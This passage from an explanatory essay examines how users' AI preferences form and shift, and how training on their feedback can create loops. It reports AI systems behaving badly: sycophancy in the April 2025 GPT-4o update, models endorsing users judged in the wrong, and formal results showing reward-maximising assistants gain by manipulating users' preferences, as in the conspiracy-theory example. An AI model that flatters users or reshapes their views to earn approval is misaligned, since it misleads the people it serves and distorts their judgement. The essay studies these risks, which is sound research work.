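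When people saw the same pair of patients more than once, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other than when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. We would expect this if people have fairly stable values but must work out each time how to trade them off.

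Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the weight they gave to each feature had changed. For 55 people, the answers varied but the fitted weights stayed relatively stable, and for 49 the reverse was true. Most people were either stable on both (147) or unstable on both (153). The last group is hard to interpret because inconsistent answers will produce different fitted weights between sessions even if the person's values haven't changed.

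People with steadier answers also tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have learned what they cared about, or become tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the choices alone don't show which. Answering the same kind of question many times may therefore change how a person judges, even when there is no product to get used to.

### What people say matters and what they reward

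If people construct every judgement from scratch, what they said earlier should not help to predict their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) offer a way to check this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which analyses 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people in PRISM. Before talking to any model, these people had rated how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe.

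The strongest predictor of ratings they found was length, which the survey hadn't asked about. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings went with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or phrases like "as an AI" with scores 2.1 points lower. These are associations, but they hold after accounting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

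Chen and colleagues measured in two ways whether people rewarded the qualities they had said they valued, and got different results. They first used simple properties of the text, such as the count of numbers and names as a sign of factual content. On average, people's stated priorities had no detectable connection with how much these properties affected their ratings. But people who said they cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong in it.

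The reasons people gave for choosing an answer also closely matched how factual or helpful they had found it, but hardly matched its measurable features. The email writer might truthfully say that she picked draft A because it was clear, without realising how much the bullet points made it seem clear.

The best evidence that preferences aren't entirely made up at the moment of asking concerns answer length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Individuals also differed consistently in how much weight they gave length. It would barely matter to someone one standard deviation below average, and would matter nearly twice as much as usual to someone one standard deviation above. But even a real preference can be very hard to see in one person's ratings, and with about six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues couldn't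 reliably tell who gave length more weight and who gave it less.

Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between experienced and inexperienced users in how well their priorities matched their ratings. Using an assistant could still change what people like, because experienced users could like different things and still rate in line with their priorities just as well. The data are also from late 2023, when few participants used an assistant daily.

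*PRISM-X* surveyed some of the same people again in September 2025. By then 76% were using AI more often, and the share using it daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This seems to be evidence against both the idea that people make up their preferences when asked and the idea that their preferences change lastingly. But Wu's participants readily defended choices they hadn't made, so it isn't surprising that people endorse a statement they did write. The statements were also general, so the email writer could have asked for "clear, concise" answers in both years even if her idea of concise had grown from one line to three bullet points.

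### How a routine could supply the cues

People's judgements can be made up when they are asked and still depend on routine, if the routine provides the material for them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who held that people carry a mixture of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

Suppose the email writer decides between the drafts by the first consideration that occurs to her, picking A if it is courtesy and B if it is brevity. Before she had an assistant, each came first half the time, so she would have picked A half the time. After six months of use and 4,000 courteous drafts, courtesy comes first 70% of the time, so she picks A 70% of the time. She still has no settled opinion about these drafts, and her answer varies from day to day.

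The wording of the question also affects what comes to mind. If the developer asked which email she would rather receive on a busy morning, she would probably think of brevity more often. The two claims conflict only if the question supplies all the cues. In that case, newcomers and daily users would give the same mix of answers to the same question, so a difference between randomly assigned groups would be evidence that some cues come from elsewhere.

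Using the assistant could also make her judgements less constructed. On Fischhoff's view, people develop worked-out opinions about things they know well, and after six months she knows assisted email well. If newcomers are less consistent than daily users, a developer who removes inconsistent raters would mostly remove newcomers and keep the people whose taste the product has had most time to shape. None of these studies tested whether consistency rises with assistant use, but it would be easy to check.

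A constructed judgement can also last. Wu cites a study in which people who had accepted a swapped photograph favoured that face in later choices. The email writer may likewise have approved her first few courteous drafts for no particular reason, and then come to think of herself as someone who writes that way.

### Telling instability, construction and change apart

A researcher can find out why the email writer picked draft A by asking her again under different conditions, but not by asking her only once. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own, although all three could be true of the same person.

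| Explanation | Same question, a few days later | Same drafts, different way of asking | Same question, after six months of randomly assigned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random instability | Some answers change, in both directions | No consistent shift | No difference between users and non-users |
| Construction from the question | Similar answers if the wording and layout are the same | A shift in a predictable direction, which reverses with the old format | No difference, if both groups see the same format |
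| Lasting change from use | Similar answers | Users still lean further towards A than non-users | Users have moved towards A and non-users haven't |

If using the assistant supplies the cues, as in the example above, the last two columns would both show an effect. Users would lean further towards A than non-users, and both groups would still respond to the wording.

Averaging over many raters helps only with random instability. Suppose that newcomers would split evenly between the two drafts if asked neutrally, but the layout of the comparison makes bullet points stand out and adds 10 percentage points to draft A's share, and six months of using the assistant adds another 15. If a developer asks 100 daily users, the result will typically be about 4 points away from 75%. With 10,000 daily users, the typical error falls to less than half a point. The larger sample doesn't bring the result any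 closer to 50%, because the raters share the influences of layout and use, and averaging cancels out only the accidents that differ between them.

Developers can cancel out some shared influences by varying them. If they randomly choose which draft appears on the left, any advantage of that position will help each draft equally often. They can do the same with wording or layout. But they can't randomly assign raters' past use of the assistant, so the 15 points from that use remain.

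None of the studies here has all the data the table requires. Keswani and colleagues repeated their questions but didn't vary what people used between sessions. *PRISM-X* studied the same people before and after a large rise in AI use, but the second time they judged new answers from new models. If some of them had also re-rated the answers they saw in 2023, the researchers could have compared people whose AI use had risen sharply with people whose use had hardly changed. Those groups would have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned them to use AI more, but the comparison would have been a more direct test of whether tastes had changed than asking people if they still agreed with themselves.

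## What training does with judgements that use has shaped

Suppose six months of use has moved the email writer and the developer's other users slightly towards draft A. The developer now trains the next version of the assistant on their choices. The shift in taste could stay small, grow with each new version or fade away. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what determines the outcome.

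### A loop with two kinds of answer

Suppose the assistant writes two kinds of reply, warm ones like draft A and plain ones like draft B, and let *p* be the share of warm ones. Users come to like what they are used to reading. Their preference for warm over plain, measured as a difference in Bradley–Terry scores, is

$$b(2p-1)$$

where *b* is the strength of the habit. Users who see both kinds equally often have no preference. If every reply is warm, the preference is *b*, and if every reply is plain, it is −*b*.

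Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a model trained only to raise its score can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Call the weight of this penalty β, and let the starting model write both kinds of reply equally often. Training then leads to the share *p*′ that maximises

$$p'\,b(2p-1) - \beta\left[p'\ln 2p' + (1-p')\ln 2(1-p')\right]$$

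The first term is the average reward, counting a plain reply as zero. The expression in brackets is zero when the two kinds are equally common, and grows as one kind takes over. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = *b*(2*p* − 1)/β, so the next version's share of warm replies is

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b(2p-1)}{\beta}\right)$$

If β = 0.25, *b* = 0.8 and the first version writes 60% warm replies, users' preference is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so they pick the warm reply in about 54 comparisons out of 100. Dividing 0.16 by β gives 0.64, so the next version writes 65% warm replies. Its users get used to those replies, and the developer then collects new comparisons from them.

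| Version | *b* = 0.8, starting at 0.60 | *b* = 0.8, starting at 0.40 | *b* = 0.4, starting at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Fourth | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Fifth | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Eventually | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The share in the first column rises for two reasons. With a penalty this light, training exaggerates users' existing preferences, so a 54% share of choices becomes a 65% share of replies. If users' tastes never changed, the share would still reach 65% but would stay there. It rises further because users adapt to each version.

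Whether the loop runs away depends on what happens close to an even split. Let the share be 0.5 + ε, where ε is small. The preference is then 2*b*ε, and because the logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, the next version's share is about

$$0.5 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{2b\varepsilon}{\beta} = 0.5 + \frac{b}{2\beta}\,\varepsilon$$

The deviation grows if the habit strength *b* is greater than 2β and shrinks if *b* is smaller. With β at 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. A habit strength of 0.8 multiplies a small deviation by 1.6 each round. A habit strength of 0.4 multiplies it by 0.8, so the share returns to 0.50 from either side. The developer could also stop the loop by doubling β, which would raise the threshold to 1, but the assistant would then learn less from every judgement, including those that reflect real improvements.

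Users end up approving of either outcome. They pick the warm reply in 67% of comparisons when 95% of replies are warm, and the plain one in 67% when only 5% are warm. A developer who surveys them will find a two-thirds majority for whatever the assistant currently does, so approval can't show which outcome serves users better. The developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on users' preferences, such as how many follow-up messages each kind of email causes.

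The loop can settle on the style that newcomers like less. Add a constant, *a*, for the appeal of warm replies to someone who has seen both kinds equally often, so that the preference becomes *a* + *b*(2*p* − 1). Let *a* be −0.05, which means such a person picks the warm reply 49% of the time. If *b* is 0.8 and the first version writes 60% warm replies, the assistant still ends up writing about 93% warm replies. If the first version had written 58% warm replies, the assistant would have ended up writing mostly plain ones. A difference that small could arise by chance from the example answers the developer used.

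If people tire of what they read most, *b* is negative, and the loop corrects itself as long as the effect is mild. With *b* at −0.4, a starting value of 0.60 leads to 0.42, then 0.56, then 0.45, and the swings die out. If *b* were below −2β, each version would overshoot by more than the last. The month-long experiment with warm models suggested that the sign of *b* may depend on whether the developer asks about enjoyment or attachment.

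The threshold also assumes that every version starts from the same model. If the developer instead trained each version from the one before, the changes would add up:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{b(2p-1)}{\beta}$$

Near an even split, each round would then multiply a deviation by 1 + *b*/(2β). This is more than 1 for any positive *b*, so even a weak habit would eventually push the assistant to one extreme. OpenAI describes starting post-training from a pre-trained base model, which is closer to the fixed-start case, although example answers from existing models may pass on some of an earlier version's style.

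Real training is more complicated, in ways that would weaken the loop. The other reward signals, such as those for correctness and safety, can keep a style in place whatever users have come to like. The email writer also reads messages that no assistant wrote, and she may need months to get used to a new style, while the developer retrains every few weeks.

### When changing the user raises the reward

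Each round of training in this loop takes users' preferences as given, and their tastes change as a by-product. If training instead rewards an answer for what happens afterwards, it creates an incentive to change users, because an answer that makes a user easier to please can lead to higher reward later.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of this. It starts with the Markov decision process, the standard description of reinforcement learning. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward set by a rule that never changes, and moves to another state. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

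Carroll and colleagues add the person who does the evaluating. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here *S* is the set of states and *A* is the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, each covering her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the assistant. The transition function *T* gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, so the same action can be good under one reward function and bad under another. If no policy is best under all of them, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which evaluation counts.

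Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he rates each one at +100. If the assistant stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

A developer might score each action by what Bob thinks at that moment. If inaction counts as zero, a policy of always showing him conspiracies scores −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. Over any period longer than two steps, the policy that converts him therefore has the highest total. No one told the assistant to change Bob's mind, and his later ratings are sincere.

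Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences and an action that permanently switches her from the first to the second. If the assistant can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could without switching her, every optimal policy makes the switch when the period is long enough. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions with deterministic effects, but the result holds whether or not the change is good for her.

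Training an assistant to optimise over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates other problems, so no period is safe in general. An assistant that optimises only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, and it can't learn a kind of influence that takes ten steps to work. But a short period also favours clickbait, because training then counts the click and not the user's later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored optimising its recommendations over longer periods.

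For the email writer, a short view would score each draft by her choice between A and B. A long view might score it by her satisfaction over the following six months. The longer measure would count against a draft whose closing offer pleases her today but brings three unwanted phone calls on Friday. It would also reward drafts that left her less able to write for herself, if that made her rate later drafts more highly.

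### Eight ways to decide whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences can change. Each has a plausible motivation but goes wrong in at least one simple example.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
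| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The views she would have developed without the assistant | It can still favour unwanted influence, and ignores ways the assistant could help her improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but only among policies that leave her natural development unchanged | Little may remain except doing nothing |
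| Myopic reward | The person's, one step ahead | It can favour clickbait, and the assistant is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All the views she could come to hold, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy left |

A developer could try to solve the habit problem by training on initial reward, meaning what newcomers like. In Bob's case, this works only if the developer asks him before he sees any conspiracy theories. If he is already a believer, the objective rewards the assistant for keeping him one, and for winning him back if he ever recovers. Retraining on fresh judgements may not help, because Bob, like the users in the loop, approves of the views he has ended up with and would ask for more of the same.

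Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to take up poetry and to continue even after he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training language models on human feedback is closest to final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them. An answer can therefore gain by winning over its rater as she reads, through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward facts. The same table also lists this kind of training under myopic reward, since each comparison usually covers a single answer. Neither match is exact, but both describe influence within one answer, which is much smaller than steering a user over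 six months.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", and "Pareto" refers to a further rule for choosing among the policies that qualify. It permits influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could reach. For Bob, only inaction passes this test. The email writer's case is easier, because she would probably prefer a correct draft of either kind to no draft, both by her current preferences and by those she had when she liked one-line replies. The assistant could therefore help her, but the test might not determine whether the draft should end with an offer to talk.

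All eight objectives involve this trade-off. An objective that leaves the assistant free to be useful also leaves room for influence the person would have objected to, and ruling out that influence can rule out most help as well. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will remove the problem, but they note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

The formalism also can't show which changes are improvements. The numbers stay the same if we replace the conspiracy theories with MacIntyre's chess lessons, which the child rates at −100 before learning the game and +100 afterwards, but most people would want the influence in that case. Before choosing an objective, a developer therefore needs some view about what is good for the person, or about which ways of changing her are acceptable.

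The examples are deliberately small and show only that each objective can fail. They also assume that the developer knows every preference the person might come to hold and what she would have been like without the assistant. A real developer knows neither, so choosing an objective is even harder in practice.

### Users who sort themselves by politics

Feedback can amplify differences between assistants even if no user's preferences change, because people can choose which assistant to give their feedback to. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if Democrats and Republicans prefer different assistants and each assistant learns from its own users. As the assistants drift apart, each becomes more attractive to its existing users. The paper calls this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

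For the first step, Törnberg and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared the output of four AI systems and then chose one to help them with questions they were paid to answer accurately. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Of all participants, 71% went back to a model they had preferred before. The researchers don't attribute this to inertia alone, since people who return to a model may still like it.

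To test the second step, they trained pairs of identical open models on synthetic feedback built from real survey answers. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They then asked both models 160 new questions, chosen because the parties answer them very differently. The paired models answered 41% of the questions differently for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs for each pair, the differences followed party lines on average.

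Some of that disagreement could be due to chance, because the researchers didn't train pairs of models on the same audience for comparison. The consistent political direction is better evidence than the amount of disagreement. The 90/10 split and intense training make this a stress test. With gentler training, Qwen and Mistral pairs disagreed on only 3–4% of the questions.

The third step simulates 5,000 users who repeatedly choose among four assistants according to political fit. Each assistant then moves towards the average feedback of its current users, while a penalty pulls all four back towards a common baseline. Small initial differences grew, and the assistants mostly kept their original order from left to right. The correlation between their starting and final positions was 0.974.

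Differences grow when users respond strongly enough to political fit, and assistants respond strongly enough to feedback, relative to the strength of the penalty. This condition has the same form as *b* > 2β in the loop with warm and plain replies. The measured choices are compatible with the condition being met or not, because the same gap between the parties could come from people who care a lot about a small difference or a little about a large one.

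Nobody has shown that users would sort themselves between the models this training produced, as opposed to existing brands with public reputations. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a blind choice between their own trained models as the obvious test. Until someone runs that test, the spiral is a demonstration of what could happen, based on two steps that researchers have tested separately.

Pooling feedback largely prevents the spiral. In a single-run test with a smaller Qwen model, disagreement between the paired models fell from 32% with separate audiences to 4% when both learned from the whole population. Pooling works because the two audiences influence the models in different directions, and averaging largely cancels those influences. It would do much less to counter a habit that nearly all users share. A stronger penalty would slow both processes.

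### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The clearest public case of user feedback changing an assistant for the worse is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and fresher data. It also added the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

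OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and comparison results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

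OpenAI's update shows that a reward based partly on users' approval can contribute to answers that the developer considers bad for them. A live test can miss the problem because, if people's ratings favour agreement, both the reward and the test will favour an agreeable model. However, OpenAI doesn't report what the update would have been like without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it's uncertain how much they contributed.

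The episode is not evidence of a loop, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before it could train another version on the reactions of people who had grown used to this one. It also doesn't show why users liked agreement. The users in the live comparison already used ChatGPT, so past use might have shaped their preference, but they could equally have had it before they started.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would penalise flattery that users come to resent, but Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests it could also reward an assistant for changing users so that flattery satisfies them. A satisfaction survey after six months would count that change as a success. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each release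 and hold back a model whose behaviour raised concerns, even if users in a live test liked it. This avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on users' approval.

### Claude conversations that users approved of

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar conflict between approval and benefit in ordinary use of Claude. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that no person had to read them. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs about reality, replacing her own value judgements with the assistant's, or leading her to hand over actions that ought to express her values.

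The classification treats help with low-stakes tasks as harmless, so the email writer's request for a reply about a deadline would not count. Her use of the assistant would count if it wrote all her messages to a partner she was thinking of leaving and she sent them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were less common, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day at these rates, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

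These figures measure potential, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent messages the assistant drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the assistant.

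To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own. These signs often included expressions of regret.

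People can lower their rating of an answer once they have seen it go wrong. If they never find out, or if the answer itself has convinced them that nothing is wrong, their approval goes into the training data unchanged.

However, the comparison is between different conversations, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating also applied to the whole conversation, and a person in distress who feels heard may give a thumbs-up for reasons unrelated to the risky part. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so it isn't explained just by people giving more generous ratings when they talk about relationships.

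They also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour risky ones, as the thumbs ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. If the reward model favoured risky answers, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew, but the rate hardly changed.

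So this reward model neither amplified nor corrected the problem. Because the prompts were artificial, the result is limited evidence about everyday use, but it weakens the simple story that training makes whatever users approve of more common.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers can more easily separate whether people approve of an answer from whether it benefits them when the researchers decide which answer each person gets. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*).

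The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, took the user's side. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. Forum users are not an ideal standard of right and wrong, although the researchers got similar results with other human judges. Newer models may behave differently.

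In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Each person was randomly assigned a version that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. People who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

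The other two experiments used imagined disputes in which the forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other party, 75% of the people who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

The claim of harm is easiest to defend for the imagined disputes, because independent judges had ruled on who was at fault. In the live conversations, participants may sometimes have been right not to back down. Cheng and colleagues also didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show whether participants were drawn to endorsement or put off by criticism, though training on their ratings would have a similar effect either way.

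Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred agreement after a single answer or one short conversation. As in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison, the preference appeared without weeks of assigned use. Cheng and colleagues also found that the effect of endorsement did not vary significantly with how much a person used AI. This is only weak evidence against a role for habit, because people choose how much to use AI and the study could have missed a modest difference.

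The third experiment offers a better clue. Everyone in it read answers written by an AI, but half were told that a person had written theirs. People thought more highly of an answer when they believed a person had written it, but they preferred answers that took their side whichever source they believed in. People seem to bring a liking for agreement to assistants from the rest of their lives.

### A taste that training finds and a taste that use creates

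The update to GPT-4o, the ratings of Claude and the experiments on advice suggest that users reward some answers that serve them badly. That doesn't by itself show that habitual use created the preference. In the loop's notation, these cases are evidence that *a*, the appeal of agreement to someone with no particular history, is positive, but they leave *b* unknown.

A positive *a* is enough for training to make the model more agreeable, even if use has no effect on anyone's taste. Suppose *a* is 0.3, so that newcomers pick the agreeable answer 57% of the time. With β at 0.25, one round of training raises the share of agreeable answers from 50% to 77%, where it stays. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models in this direction, though they didn't test it.

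Now suppose that use does strengthen the taste, with *b* at 0.4, which is too weak to start a runaway loop on its own. The first round again gives 77%, because users had previously seen both kinds of answer equally often. The second round gives 89% and the third 92%, and the share settles at about 93%. So a habit that would fade out by itself can add a good deal to a preference that people already had.

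If *b* is zero, a single correction for people's liking for agreement will keep working. If *b* is positive, the right correction changes as users get used to each new version. One round of training looks the same in both cases, so the developer would have to follow the choices of newcomers and daily users over several releases to tell them apart.

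## Asking users for considered judgements

A developer who suspects that six months of use has influenced the email writer's choices can still ask her, but with a different question or at a different time. The aim is to get her considered judgement, made after weighing reasons, alternatives and, where possible, consequences. She clicked on draft A after a few seconds, before her colleague had read the email.

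When a user quickly clicks on the email she prefers, her choice can be faulty in several ways. She may have misjudged how the colleague receiving it would react, not worked out what she cares about in an email, or thought only of herself and not of the colleague. A method that corrects one of these faults may not correct the others, and it may not remove a preference that came from using the assistant.

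### Waiting for the outcome

The simplest change is to ask users again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that does this for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model checks whether a conversation falls under one of nine topics, including travel, shopping and email drafting. If it does, the extension asks the user to rate the answer on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust. When she later opens an email in Gmail that has the same topic and similar wording to an earlier conversation, the extension shows her the original exchange and asks her to rate it again.

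Eight regular users of assistants installed BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and 32 of the 40 trust ratings that changed went down. Most of the changed ratings for accuracy and clarity also went down, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). That is weak evidence, because the researchers tested five qualities. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, they would have had about a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05. They also had no comparison group that rated the answers twice without a related email in between.

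The interviews show more clearly why a delay could matter. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it in an email to colleagues, one of whom then told her that the employer had repealed the policy. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project with the assistant, and raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance. Both learned something they couldn't have known when they first rated the answer.

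BITE can easily miss the outcome that matters, though. It asks for a second rating only if more than half of the different words in an email and a conversation, taken together, appear in both. Suppose the email writer's conversation contains 60 different words and her colleague's whole reply is four of them. The overlap is only 4/60, or 0.07, so the reply doesn't trigger a second rating, even though it settles whether draft A worked. Outcomes that never reach her inbox don't trigger one either.

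Delayed ratings are also expensive. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant between $40 and $100, or $4.50 to $11 for each pair of ratings, although participants also kept a daily diary. The method requires access to people's email, and it may change how they judge. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the assistant affirmed her. People who know how something turned out may also wrongly believe they had expected it, so a later rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

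#### Simulating the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, replaced the wait with a simulation. In their main example, a shop's chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't. A simulated shopper, who might need a television with 8K resolution, questions the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the television isn't 8K. A judge compares the service with that of another chatbot only after this simulation, and the researchers train on these comparisons.

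In simplified form, an immediate judgement and a hindsight judgement are two averages:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s;\theta)] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s;\theta)]$$

*U* is how good a situation *s* is for the shopper, given her preferences θ. In the first average, *b* is what she believes after talking to the chatbot. In the second, *w* is the simulator's prediction, which doesn't use the chatbot's sales talk as input.

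Suppose a television is worth 1 to her if it meets her needs and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot leaves her 90% sure that the television is 8K, the immediate value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the television isn't 8K, the hindsight value is −1. Training on immediate judgements rewards the chatbot for exaggerating. Training on hindsight judgements avoids this even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told her.

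Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met their requirements, asked everyone for a second rating, and let buyers return the product.

| What the researchers trained the chatbot on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Rate of regret |
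|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to reject the one that misled people. This is much stronger evidence for using later judgements than the BITE study provides. The results also suggest that training on later judgements can affect behaviour elsewhere. Liang and colleagues trained only on shopping, but on a general test the hindsight version became slightly less sycophantic than the original model, and the other version became slightly more sycophantic.

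However, a language model, not a person, made all the comparisons used for training. And in a shop, a single hidden fact can decide whether the advice was good, whereas an email's success depends on how a colleague reacts, which is harder to simulate. A simulator trained on a lot of assistant-written correspondence may predict that colleagues appreciate draft A.

A more basic limit is that hindsight can correct what a person expects but not what she likes, because the same θ appears in both averages. If the email writer likes closing offers only because she has read 4,000 of them, she may still like them after hearing that her colleague replied promptly.

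### Questioning the user first

A developer can also help a user work out what she likes before recording her judgement. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that interviews each user and turns the interview into a personal reward model. In their first study, 21 participants defined respectful behaviour for a character that picks apples on a small grid shared with three others.

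The system first sorts examples of the character's behaviour into groups and picks a typical one from each. The participant says whether each example is respectful and why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. She replies, and if her view has changed, she can go through the examples again.

Next, the system looks for the example it finds hardest to classify. It calculates the probability *p* that she would call each one respectful and scores its own uncertainty as

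$$1 - |p - (1-p)|$$

An example with *p* = 0.55 scores 0.9, and one with *p* = 0.95 scores 0.1, so the system asks the user about the first. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to classify new examples for her.

Afterwards, participants labelled 50 examples themselves. The system's labels matched theirs 68% of the time, after adjusting for how common each label was, compared with 59% for a version that was given the same kinds of examples and explanations but had no reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the labels matched 65% of the time with the dialogue and 53% without it.

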